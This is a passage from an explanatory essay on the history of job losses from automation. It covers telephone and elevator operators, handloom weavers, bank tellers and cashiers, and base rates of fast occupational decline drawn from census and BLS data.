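Y_ijt is an outcome, such as the share of women of age j in city i who worked as operators in census year t. D^s_it is 1 if the city had converted s years earlier, and s is negative for years before conversion. Each β_s is the change in the outcome since the period just before conversion. ζ_ij accounts for lasting differences between cities, η_jt for national trends at each age, and X_ijt for city size. ε_ijt is the error term. If the converted cities had already been following a different trend, the β_s for the years before conversion would differ from zero. There was little sign of this for employment, marriage or school enrolment.

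The number of young, white, American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent, which removed almost 2 percent of all the jobs this group held in a typical converted city. A larger share of these women lost a possible first job, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year and were replaced. About 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

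### Younger women and the operators already at work

Young women who came of age after a conversion were about as likely to have a job as those who came of age before it. Operators' share of the jobs held by women aged 16 to 25 fell by 1.5 percentage points. Restaurant work gained 0.8 points and secretarial work and typing gained 0.5, which offset most of the loss. Secretarial jobs paid about as well as operator jobs, but restaurant jobs paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in them.

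The estimated effect on the overall employment rate was close to zero (0.03 percentage points), but by the usual statistical standard, the margin of error includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The wage data are weaker. They show no clear drop, but a change of 10 percent in either direction could have gone undetected.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this to other employers finding uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. The new jobs did not come from cheaper calls, since telephone companies often raised their rates when they converted to dialling, and the study estimates that dialling saved less than 1.5 hours a year per business telephone. The recovery depended on the local economy. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's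 employment fell after conversion.

The women already working at the switchboard did worse. Most women changed their names when they married, which made them hard to follow from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross linked their records using family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods. They then checked whether the operators had fallen further behind these women in cities that converted than in cities that did not.

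Ten years later, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, conversion raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points.

These effects look small next to a 50 to 80 percent fall in young women's operator jobs because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. With 40 percent leaving each year, an exchange that stopped replacing them would lose half its staff in about 16 months, well within the time it took to prepare a conversion. Attrition could therefore absorb much of the cut, but it did little for the minority who had made a career of the work and had few comparable jobs to go to.

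A 1933 US Women's Bureau report surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between, and many earned less than before. James Feigenbaum's *Adjusting to Automation*, published in Broadstreet, recounts that when Indianapolis converted in 1925, a local newspaper reassured readers that 25 of the 250 operators would soon be married. Feigenbaum's study with Gross found no clear rise in marriage among displaced operators.

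### Sudden local losses, slow national decline

These local collapses barely show in national figures. The table gives the counts for both occupations from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*, which also lists detailed occupations.

| Census | Telephone operators | Elevator operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 19,000 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 98,000 | 25,000 |
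| 1920 | 190,000 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 249,000 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 214,000 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 375,000 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 372,000 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 420,000 | 37,000 |

The number of telephone operators fell in the 1930s, when dial service was spreading and the economy was in depression. It then rose by three-quarters in the 1940s, partly because wartime limits on copper stopped new conversions to dial service. In 1970, half a century after AT&T's first dial exchange, the United States had more than twice as many operators as in 1920.

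The gradual spread of conversions explains much of this. If every exchange loses half its operators when it converts, and the conversions are spread evenly over 60 years, the national loss each year is less than 1 percent of the original workforce. Growth in telephone use can easily offset that. Hotels, hospitals and large firms were also hiring operators for their own switchboards, and long-distance calls still needed operators. Total employment in the telephone and telegraph industry rose from 669,000 in 1950 to 1.21 million in 1982, according to FRED's *Full-time and part-time employees*. Morven's *The Operator* records that in 1969 an AT&T vice president was still telling colleagues that the company had "so many jobs to fill". Operators' wages were slipping by then, and white women could earn more elsewhere.

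The loss of operator jobs showed up in the age of the workforce before it showed up clearly in its size. Telephone companies employed about 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a decline of only 1.7 percent a year. But the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 108,000 to 42,000, or 9 percent a year, while the number of other operators grew. Longer schooling and the Depression contributed, but dial telephones had also eliminated the simpler work that companies gave to beginners.

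The number of operators nationally collapsed after 1970. Conversable Economist gives 342,000 operators at telephone companies in 1950, 40,000 in 1984 and fewer than 2,000 by 2020. The decline averaged 6.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1984, but was probably much faster towards the end of that period, since the census total was still rising in 1970. From 1984 to 2020 it averaged at least 8 percent a year. Data USA's *Telephone operators*, which covers all industries, shows a fall from about 43,000 in 2014 to 28,000 in 2023, or 4.8 percent a year.

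Conversable Economist also says another million or so operators worked at private switchboards in 1950, which would mean one in 13 working women was an operator. The census counted only 375,000 operators of all kinds that year. The larger figure may include receptionists and clerks who ran a switchboard as part of another job.

People who knew the industry both overestimated and underestimated the pace of automation. Rose Sullivan told a congressional committee in 1940 that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years", but that took another 38 years. In 1964 Elizabeth Faulkner Baker, who wrote about women's work and technology, suggested that the decline of operators might be nearly over. Baker reasoned that no machine in the foreseeable future could fully handle credit-card calls, conference calls or requests for information. An AT&T executive whom Baker quoted expected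 to need as many operators as before, "perhaps more". That forecast looked right in 1970 but badly wrong by 1984.

### Elevators with and without operators

Running an early elevator took some skill. The operator opened and closed the doors, pushed a handle forward to go down and pulled it back to go up, and had to stop the car level with the floor. A clumsy operator jerked passengers up and down until the car and the floor lined up (Museum of American Heritage, 2003).

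Machines took over the elevator operator's tasks one at a time. The Health Care Blog quotes a chronology by the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols that begins with push buttons in 1892. Electronic signal control, introduced in 1924, let the car stop at the right floor by itself, though an attendant still pressed the buttons. Automatic doors came in 1948. In 1950 the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas got what Nichols calls the first operatorless elevator.

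Other accounts date the automatic elevator to 1900. The two dates probably refer to different things, because a simple push-button car could serve a quiet apartment house long before a group of elevators could handle the morning rush in an office tower without staff. The number of operators began to fall almost sixty years after the first push-button elevator, but almost immediately after the Dallas installation.

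The number of elevator operators rose at every census up to 1950, as cities built more tall buildings. Signal control made the job easier in 1924 but did not eliminate it, and the number of operators rose from 41,000 in 1920 to 68,000 in 1930. After 1950 it fell by 2.3 percent a year for a decade, then by 7.1 percent a year in the 1960s. In total, 62 percent of the jobs disappeared between 1950 and 1970. The Museum of American Heritage says operators had largely vanished by about 1960, but the census counted 77,000 that year, almost twice as many as in 1920.

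Elevator operation has become the standard example of total automation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) found that elevator operator was the only occupation in the 1950 census to disappear largely because of automation.

### Did the 1945 strike finish the job off?

In September 1945, thousands of elevator operators and other building workers in New York went on strike for several days. Much of the city's office work stopped, because few people could climb thirty floors to their desks. Popular histories often treat the strike as the point after which landlords decided to do without operators.

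The numbers give this story only limited support. The country had 10,000 more elevator operators in 1950 than in 1940. The census has no figures for the years in between, so employment could have peaked around 1945 and already been falling by 1950, but it had not collapsed. Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* reproduces a November 1963 news item in which Thomas Shortman, a leader of the building workers' union, said that New York still had 35,000 operators in 1950, five years after the strike, but only 10,000 by 1963.

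That is a decline of 9.2 percent a year, far steeper than the national one. If it was steady, New York lost about 22,000 operators in the 1950s, when the whole country lost 20,000. The comparison is rough because the union and the census may have counted different people, but it suggests that the early losses were heavily concentrated in New York. The strike could explain this if it made landlords there keener to automate, but so could the city's many tall, busy office buildings, since automation pays best at large scale. The strike may have added to demand for automatic elevators, but large-scale replacement wasn't possible until the equipment could run a busy building.

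The other popular explanation is that passengers distrusted automatic elevators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, citing NPR, says that Americans took five decades to become comfortable with them. The 1963 news item describes young women in New York who refused to board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside, though they may have feared being alone with a stranger more than the machinery. Landlords had removed most of the city's operators by then, so such unease did not stop them. Distrust may have slowed adoption before 1950, but for most of those years the machines could not do the whole job in a busy building.

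The union does not seem to have prevented the losses either. A union can win contracts that keep operators in place, but any wage increase it wins also encourages automation. New York's operators were organised well enough to bring the city to a halt, yet more than two-thirds of their jobs disappeared between 1950 and 1963. In 1963 Shortman expected the elevator man to be "a thing of the past" in New York within a decade.

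Building codes could protect elevator operators' jobs by requiring an attendant, or help end them by setting safety rules that old hand-operated cars could not meet. In Bloomington, Illinois, changed safety codes and a lack of spare parts led one building to replace its old elevator, according to WGLT's *McHistory* (2024). It is unclear how many jobs codes saved or ended across the country.

Elevator operators could remain for decades where the old elevators still worked. An operator was still working in downtown Bloomington in 1981. Chicago's last operator-run elevator, in a building from 1898, ran until 2024. Parts had become hard to find, and the owners gave it up when the only person who could repair it was about to retire.

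## Weavers, bank tellers and cashiers: how demand delayed job loss

The number of telephone operators kept rising for half a century after AT&T installed its first dials, partly because telephone use grew. Cotton employment followed a similar pattern earlier and on a larger scale. During the 19th century, machines took over almost all the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of people working in cotton factories kept growing. Britain's handloom weavers did not share in this growth. Their pay fell, and their trade eventually disappeared.

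### Britain's handloom weavers

Spinning machines created a boom in handloom weaving. Cotton is first spun into yarn, which is then woven into cloth. In the early 1700s it took over 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Machines cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and about 300 by 1795, as Acemoglu and Johnson recount in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Cheaper yarn increased demand for weavers, who still worked by hand, mostly at home. The trade was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. In its best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for four days' work.

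Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it was crude and stopped often. In the first decade of the 1800s, power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast, and a boy minding two of them could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a weaver at home. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833.

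The table shows employment in the British cotton industry, from figures that George Henry Wood compiled in 1910 and Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory spinners and weavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 164,000 | 83,000 | 247,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 366,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 427,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | 394,000 |
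| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 | 330,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | 371,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |

The number of handloom weavers did not start to fall until 46 years after Cartwright's patent. It then dropped by 9 percent a year from 1831 to 1850 and by 19 percent a year from 1850 to 1862. The early figures are rough. The historian Duncan Bythell thought a peak of 200,000 to 250,000 was about right, and one estimate from the time put the number at 250,000 in 1834. If the 1834 estimate is correct, the decline started a few years later and was steeper.

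Pay fell much earlier. Handloom weavers earned an average of 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 shillings and 3 pence in 1820, and 6 shillings and 3 pence in 1830. Factory workers' pay stayed at around 10 shillings between 1806 and 1820. Near Oldham, 63 hours of handloom weaving earned 13 shillings and 9 pence in 1814 but only 4 shillings and 6 pence in 1833. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835, a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in the early 1820s, averaging the amounts for flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

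Acemoglu and Johnson link the fall in pay to the power loom, but the loom probably explains the fall after 1820 better than the fall before it. Pay fell by 6 percent a year from 1806 to 1820, when power looms were still rare, and by less than 3 percent a year in the 1820s, when they were spreading fast. In 1820 factories employed only 11,000 weavers, while 240,000 worked at handlooms. The number of handloom weavers had grown by 30 percent since 1806, so more people were competing for the work.

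Low pay probably prolonged hand weaving, since a power loom saved much less money when weavers earned 8 shillings a week than when they earned 20.

Few handloom weavers moved to better-paid factory work at first. The historian David Landes attributed this to their reluctance to give up their independence. But factories also grew too slowly to absorb many weavers until the 1820s, and they mostly hired women and children.

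Even then, factory growth did not make up for the losses. Between 1831 and 1847 factories added 90,000 workers while handloom weaving lost 187,000, so the cotton industry as a whole shrank by 23 percent. Employment in the industry did not pass its 1831 level until some time after 1856, when a weaver who had been 30 in 1831 was at least 55.

### More cloth per worker, and more workers

In the United States, power looms had almost completely replaced handlooms by 1860, according to *The Draper Loom in New England Textiles, 1894–1914*. Improvements until about 1880 made the looms faster and easier to tend. A typical weaver then tended about six plain looms, and could not manage many more because each needed attention at least every eight minutes.

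Bessen calculates that an American weaver running seven or eight power looms in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth in an hour as a weaver with one handloom in 1802. Much of the saving in labour came from what weavers learned about running the machines rather than from the inventions themselves. Bessen separately estimates that machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the 19th century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose.

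The number of jobs could grow because sales grew faster than output per worker. Across the US cotton textile industry, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold during the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Cheaper cloth was only part of the reason consumption rose, since the US population also grew about fourteenfold.

### Why demand runs out

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, argues that this kind of job growth eventually turns into decline because the elasticity of demand falls. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the model with two equations:

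p = w / A and L = D(p) / A

A is the amount of cloth one worker makes, w is the wage and p is the price of cloth. D(p) is the amount people buy at that price, and L is the number of workers needed to make it. The first equation assumes that competition forces sellers to pass the whole saving in labour on to buyers. If A rises by 1 percent, the price falls by about 1 percent and sales rise by about ε percent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by about ε − 1 percent, so it grows if ε is above one and shrinks if ε is below one.

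Suppose a mill's 100 weavers make 100,000 yards of cloth a year, and a new loom halves the labour needed per yard. If the lower price triples sales to 300,000 yards, the mill needs 150 weavers. If sales rise by only half, to 150,000 yards, it needs 75.

Bessen explains why ε falls over time by looking at what people use cloth for. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to a buyer, and curtains are worth less. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, most uses aren't worth the price, and a price cut makes many of them worthwhile. Once cloth is cheap, people already have nearly all they want, so a further cut adds little demand.

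A simple version shows how this makes jobs rise and then fall. Suppose the uses for cloth are spread evenly in value from nothing to $10 a yard, and wages do not change. The elasticity of demand at price p is p / (10 − p).

| Price per yard | Share of possible uses bought | Elasticity | Jobs (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 percent | 4 | 100 |
| $5 | 50 percent | 1 | 156 |
| $2 | 80 percent | 0.25 | 100 |
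| $1 | 90 percent | 0.11 | 56 |

When the price falls from $8 to $5, labour per yard falls by 37.5 percent but sales rise to two and a half times their previous level, so jobs increase by 56 percent. When it falls from $2 to $1, labour per yard halves but sales grow by only an eighth, so jobs fall by about 44 percent.

Bessen points out that faster technical progress creates jobs faster while demand is elastic, but it also brings the peak in employment sooner. In this example, employment peaks after about 15 years if labour per yard falls by 3 percent a year, and after about eight if it falls by 6 percent.

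Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand for three American industries near the start and end of their histories, and calls the results very rough.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The later job losses were large. US mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, a fall of more than 5 percent a year. Steelmaking jobs fell from over 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period, or about 3 percent a year. Imports caused some of these losses, particularly in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when employment in each industry fell below the model's predictions.

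The model fits past consumption very closely, but this is limited evidence for it because Bessen estimated the demand curves from that same history. The model is more convincing because it also gets the timing of the rise and fall in jobs roughly right once he adds actual figures for population, imports, productivity and working hours. Rising incomes alone probably don't explain the pattern. From 1810 to 2011, US output per person grew about 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles grew more than 800-fold and the price of cloth fell to around a thousandth of what it had been.

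The model holds only if people still do some of the work, because otherwise extra sales create no jobs, however elastic demand is. It also assumes that no close substitute for the product is getting much cheaper. Bank tellers show what can happen when a substitute does get much cheaper.

### Bank tellers and the cash machine

American banks began installing cash machines around 1970, and the machines became widespread in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They took over much of the cash handling, so each branch needed fewer tellers. An average urban branch had about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to attract customers. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent over the same period.

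Bessen made the cash machine a well-known counterexample to fears about automation. In 2016 he reported that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000, substantially faster than the labour force. He concluded that the cash machine might be typical of automation rather than an exception.

With 35 percent fewer tellers per branch and 43 percent more branches, banks would have needed about 7 percent fewer urban tellers in 2004 than in 1988 (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the new branches offset most of the loss but not all of it. Banks opened them partly because cash machines had cut costs and partly because the law had changed. States had been relaxing limits on branching since the 1970s, and a federal law of 1994 let banks open branches across state lines.

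The longer employment record also weakens the story. The number of tellers in the United States grew fastest before cash machines were common, from fewer than 300,000 around 1970 to about 500,000 in 1980. It then grew by less than 1 percent a year, about half as fast as total US employment, to reach about 600,000 in 2008.

Then it fell, to about 520,000 in 2014 and 350,000 in 2023, declining by an average of 2.4 percent a year up to 2014 and 4.3 percent a year after that. Employers' payroll counts already showed the decline when Bessen published his paper, which used household surveys.

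Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, but customers who used them often still went to the branch to pay in a cheque or sort out a problem. Online and mobile banking made branches less necessary, because customers could use a phone to move money, pay bills and deposit a cheque by photographing it.

The timing suggests that phones explain the later losses better than the earlier ones. In surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, about 6 percent of households with bank accounts mainly used mobile banking in 2013, 34 percent in 2019 and 48 percent in 2023. Too few people banked by phone in 2008 for mobile banking to have started the decline. But banking on home computers was already common, and the financial crisis led to mergers and branch closures.

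The number of bank offices fell from nearly 100,000 in 2009 to fewer than 80,000 in 2023. That decline accounts for a little under half of the fall in teller jobs, and the rest came from banks employing fewer tellers in the branches that stayed open. Many banks could cut 3 or 4 percent of these jobs a year by not replacing tellers who left, but closing a branch removes all its jobs at once.

Tellers kept their jobs alongside the cash machine for almost forty years, but this was a poor guide to what would happen next. The occupation had started to shrink by about 2008. The decline did not depend on cash machines getting better, so tracking their progress would have given little warning.

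### Cashiers and self-checkout

Barcode scanners automated part of cashiers' work before self-checkout did. Scanners, which spread widely in the 1980s, cut the time a cashier needed to check out a customer by 18 to 19 percent, according to research that Bessen cites. The number of cashiers still rose. If cashiers did nothing but check out customers, stores would have needed about 23 percent more business to keep them all employed. Population growth alone could have supplied that, since the US population grew by 24 percent between 1980 and 2000.

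Self-checkout works differently, because the shopper does most of the cashier's job. Bessen does not count this kind of self-service as automation, since it may not reduce total labour. An airport kiosk, for example, moves work from the ticket agent to the traveller. The distinction matters less for employment, because shoppers do unpaid work that the store would otherwise pay cashiers to do.

Each self-checkout machine replaces less than one cashier. If one employee watches six machines, and shoppers take twice as long as a cashier would, the machines do the work of three staffed checkouts and the store needs one employee instead of three. If 30 percent of its customers use the machines, the store needs about 20 percent fewer cashier hours. Theft, age checks and items that won't scan reduce the saving further.

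Self-checkout machines reached American supermarkets in the 1980s but took decades to become common. They handled around 30 percent of grocery transactions in 2021, according to industry surveys, roughly double the share in 2018. Cashiers also work in petrol stations, restaurants and small shops, where the machines are less common.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.55 million cashiers in 2008, 3.65 million in 2018 and 3.60 million in 2019. Their number grew by only 2.8 percent from 2008 to 2018, while total employment grew by 6.6 percent. The 2018 count was close to the 3.68 million the bureau had projected a decade earlier.

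For the following decade, the bureau projected a decline of about 0.8 percent a year, to 3.34 million cashiers by 2029, citing self-checkout, mobile payments and the transfer of checkout work to sales staff. Employment had already fallen to about 3.3 million by 2023, a decline of about 2 percent a year. The pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to machines, because it closed shops, pushed customers online and left many retailers short of staff.

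Some retailers have since removed self-checkout machines or restricted their use. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, took them out of nearly all its stores in 2023 after customers complained. In 2024 the American discount chain Dollar General removed them from about 12,000 stores to reduce theft, and Target limited most of its self-checkout lanes to ten items. These reversals may slow the loss of cashier jobs, but they don't necessarily bring jobs back. A small discount store may have only two or three people on a shift, and its manager can put one of them on the till instead of hiring a cashier.

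## How often occupations shrink quickly: the record across all jobs

Elevator operators and handloom weavers are famous because machines ended their trades. Few people write histories of trades that machines changed only a little, so the famous cases make fast displacement look more common than it is. A base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of past cases, corrects for this if the set includes every occupation, even those that changed little.

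### Every occupation from 1999 to 2018

Michael Handel built such a set for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2022. It contains the 669 US occupations that researchers can follow consistently from 1999 to 2018 in the bureau's survey of employers. Handel calculated how much employment in each grew or shrank per decade. Occupations count as small if they had fewer than 50,000 jobs in 1999 and large if they had more than 250,000.

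| Change per decade | Share of occupations | Share of all jobs | Share of jobs in small occupations | Share of jobs in large occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by 50 percent or more | 3.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 4.0 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Fell by 30 to 50 percent | 8.7 percent | 6.3 percent | 11.3 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Fell by 20 to 30 percent | 7.3 percent | 4.7 percent | 9.7 percent | 3.3 percent |
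| Fell by 10 to 20 percent | 9.3 percent | 5.3 percent | 9.8 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Fell by less than 10 percent | 13.8 percent | 16.0 percent | 11.6 percent | 16.9 percent |
| Grew by up to 10 percent | 17.2 percent | 35.2 percent | 12.2 percent | 43.0 percent |
| Grew by more than 10 percent | 40.7 percent | 31.6 percent | 41.5 percent | 28.2 percent |

About 15 percent of the 669 occupations, which held 9 percent of the jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Only 21 occupations, which held 1 percent of the jobs, shrank by half or more. In all, 42 percent of the occupations lost jobs, while total employment across the 669 grew by 17 percent.

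By this standard, US elevator operators in the 1960s were among the fastest-shrinking 3 percent of occupations. Bank tellers have declined by 4.3 percent a year since 2014, or 36 percent per decade, which would put them in the fastest 12 percent. The recent decline in cashiers, about 2 percent a year, is much less unusual, since roughly one occupation in five shrank at least that fast.

The share of occupations and the share of jobs differ because most occupations are small. In 2019 the average US occupation had about 206,000 jobs, but the median had 54,000. A count of occupations therefore reflects small occupations more than the ones where most people work.

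Large occupations shrank quickly much less often than small ones. About 6 percent of the jobs in large occupations were in occupations that shrank by 30 percent or more per decade, compared with 15 percent of the jobs in small occupations. Large occupations that halved held 0.3 percent of the group's jobs, which is too few for two occupations of that size, so only one halved. Handel also gives figures by size for declines of 25 percent or more, but they must contain an error, since they are lower than the figures for declines of 30 percent or more.

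One reason for the difference is that losing 5,000 jobs is a larger percentage of a small occupation than of a large one. Large occupations also tend to combine many kinds of work, which rarely all shrink together. Survey estimates for small occupations are less precise, so some of their swings are probably sampling error.

Because the table measures net employment change, it includes declines that machines did not cause and leaves out displacement that growing demand offset.

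Handel looked separately at 27 occupations that writers on automation had cited as vulnerable. Telemarketers and computer programmers declined most. The number of telemarketers fell by 37 percent from 1999 to 2009 and by 51 percent from 2008 to 2018, while the number of programmers fell by 30 and 41 percent over the same periods. Some of the fall in programmers probably reflects employers switching to the title of software developer. Most manual jobs on the list held steady or grew. From 2008 to 2018, employment rose by 1 percent among janitors, fell by less than 1 percent among maids and housekeepers, and rose by 28 percent among labourers who move freight and stock by hand. Employment in the 27 occupations together grew by 7.5 percent, slightly faster than total employment.

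### From the table to a named trade

The chance that the number of janitors will fall by at least 25 percent over the next ten years can be estimated from the record of large occupations, since there were about 2.1 million janitors and cleaners in 1999. Among large occupations, 9.1 percent of jobs were in occupations that shrank by 20 percent or more per decade, and 5.8 percent were in occupations that shrank by 30 percent or more. The figure for a decline of at least 25 percent lies between them, at about 7 percent.

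For a trade with 30,000 workers, the same method gives about 20 percent. Both figures are probably a little low for a single decade, because the table averages over 19 years, so growth in a good decade partly offsets losses in the bad one before it.

The next step is to adjust for what is known about the trade. The usual method is to convert the probability to odds and multiply by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the evidence is before a fast decline than otherwise:

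odds after = odds before × P(evidence | fast decline) / P(evidence | no fast decline)

The evidence might be that a machine already on sale can do most of a janitor's work. If such a machine existed for half of the occupations that went on to shrink quickly and for a tenth of the others, figures chosen only for illustration, the likelihood ratio would be five. Multiplying the odds by five would raise a probability of 7 percent (odds of 0.075) to about 27 percent (odds of 0.376).

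Even strong evidence leaves a fast decline less likely than not in this example. The probability would exceed 50 percent only if the evidence were more than 13 times as common before fast declines as in other cases. A successful demonstration is much weaker evidence than a machine on sale, because many machines, such as Rust's cotton picker, had no effect on employment for decades after their inventors demonstrated them.

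### One occupation in 271

Bessen looked at a longer period, 1950 to 2010, and found that automation largely explains the disappearance of only one occupation, elevator operator. That is 0.4 percent of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census.

Other occupations ended because demand for them disappeared, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen does not count obsolescence as automation, because customers stopped wanting the service rather than getting it from a machine. The distinction matters for theories of automation, but telegraph operators still lost their jobs to new technology.

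The count also leaves out every occupation that shrank without disappearing. The number of telephone operator jobs fell by almost 90% between 1950 and 2014, but the occupation still existed. Typesetters lost much of their work to graphic designers once desktop publishing software let designers lay out pages themselves.

Broad census categories hide other losses. Cotton picking by hand almost vanished in the United States, but pickers were only some of the people the census counted as farm labourers. Tens of thousands of boys and young men set up pins in bowling alleys until automatic pinsetters replaced them. They do not appear in Bessen's result, presumably because the census grouped them with other workers. The census also merges occupations that have become very small, but Bessen checked what happened to each 1950 occupation that it later renamed or merged, so mergers alone do not explain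 the low count.

### A calm period in a longer history

Handel's figures come from an unusually calm time. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. Their measure, churn, adds up the changes in each occupation group's share of employment over a decade:

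C = Σ_i |s_i,t+10 − s_i,t|

Here s_i,t is group i's share of all workers in year t. The vertical bars turn losses into positive numbers, so a loss counts as much as a gain. Sales occupations fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds 1.4. Every shift counts twice, once where the share falls and once where it rises, so churn of 10 points means 5 percent of employment has moved between groups.

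Deming and colleagues sorted occupations into 20 broad groups so that distant decades could be compared. Churn was highest from 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points over those years, and the share in transport occupations fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railways. The period from 1880 to 1900 also had more churn than any decade of the computer age, although it covers twenty years because the 1890 data are missing. The 1990s and the 2010s up to 2019 were among the calmest decades, and the 2000s were nearly as calm.

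In *False Alarmism* (2017), Atkinson and Wu reached a similar conclusion using more detailed occupations. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which published the paper, is a think tank that argues for faster technological change. The table shows the paper's main churn series, which sorts all jobs into the occupations of the 1950 census.

| Period | Churn as a share of jobs at the start |
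|---|---|
| 1850s and 1860s | over 50 percent per decade |
| 1880–1900 | 22 percent over twenty years |
| 1920–1980 | over 25 percent per decade |
| 1980s and 1990s | about 20 percent per decade |
| 2000–2010 | 14 percent |
| 2010–2015 | 6 percent over five years |

Measured with the 2010 occupational categories instead, churn was 46 percent in the 1960s, 18 percent in the 2000s and 10 percent from 2010 to 2015. The newer categories show more change because they list jobs that barely existed in 1950 separately.

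ITIF compares each occupation's growth with that of the whole workforce and divides the total difference by the number of jobs at the start. If the workforce grows by a fraction g, the result is (1 + g) times the churn calculated with the formula that Deming and colleagues use. The workforce grew by more than 40 percent per decade in the 19th century, so ITIF's figure of 60 percent for the 1850s corresponds to churn of at most 43 percent on that formula. The correction is too small to change the contrast between the 1960s and the 2000s.

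The figures for 2010 to 2015 look low because they cover only half a decade. If change had continued at the same pace, churn for the full decade would have been about 12 percent with the old categories and 20 percent with the new ones. Those rates are close to those of the 2000s, so the data support a calm period since 2000 but not a further drop in churn after 2010.

Atkinson and Wu also added up the jobs lost in occupations that shrank in absolute terms. These losses averaged 5.9 percent of all jobs per decade in the 20th century. They peaked at almost 9 percent in the 1940s, when the number of farm labourers fell by 557,000 and the number of household workers by 452,000. The losses came to 4.1 percent in the 2000s.

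Absolute job losses were low in the mid-19th century, despite high churn, because the workforce was growing so fast. If an occupation's share of employment falls by a fifth while the workforce grows by 40 percent, the occupation ends up with 12 percent more jobs. If the workforce grows by only 7 percent, about the US rate from 2008 to 2018, the occupation loses 14 percent of its jobs. The same fall in share is therefore more likely to put people out of their jobs today than in 1860.

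This suggests that 7 percent is too low a starting probability for janitors if the next decade is less calm. Absolute job losses were about 1.4 times as high in an average 20th-century decade as in the 2000s, and churn in the 1960s was about 2.6 times as high. Multiplying 7 percent by these ratios gives 10 to 18 percent. The range is rough, because neither ratio measures how often a single occupation collapses. The lower end may be more relevant to trades outside farming, because some of the earlier churn came from a move out of farming that can't be repeated. Farm occupations accounted for a third of all churn in the first decade of the 20th century but less than 3 percent since the 1970s.

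### Signs of faster change

Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s. When Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2022, churn was higher than in any decade since the 1970s. Part of the increase comes from measuring over twelve years instead of ten. The rest happened around the pandemic, which closed restaurants and shops and sent office workers home, so it is hard to know how much will last.

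They point to four changes in the mix of jobs, some of which began before the pandemic. From 2016 to 2022, the shares of employment in low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about two percentage points, while the share in high-paid occupations rose by about four. In earlier decades, low-paid work had grown along with high-paid work. Jobs in cleaning, food service and personal care stopped growing in the early 2010s. Science, engineering and computing jobs rose from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024.

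The fourth change is in retail sales, where they report a 25 percent decline in employment in a decade. That figure is the decline in retail's share of all jobs, from 7.5 percent in 2013 to 5.7 percent in 2023. The number of retail sales workers fell by 850,000 from roughly 10 million in 2013, a loss of about 9 percent, or less than 1 percent a year. The rest of the fall in share came from growth in other occupations.

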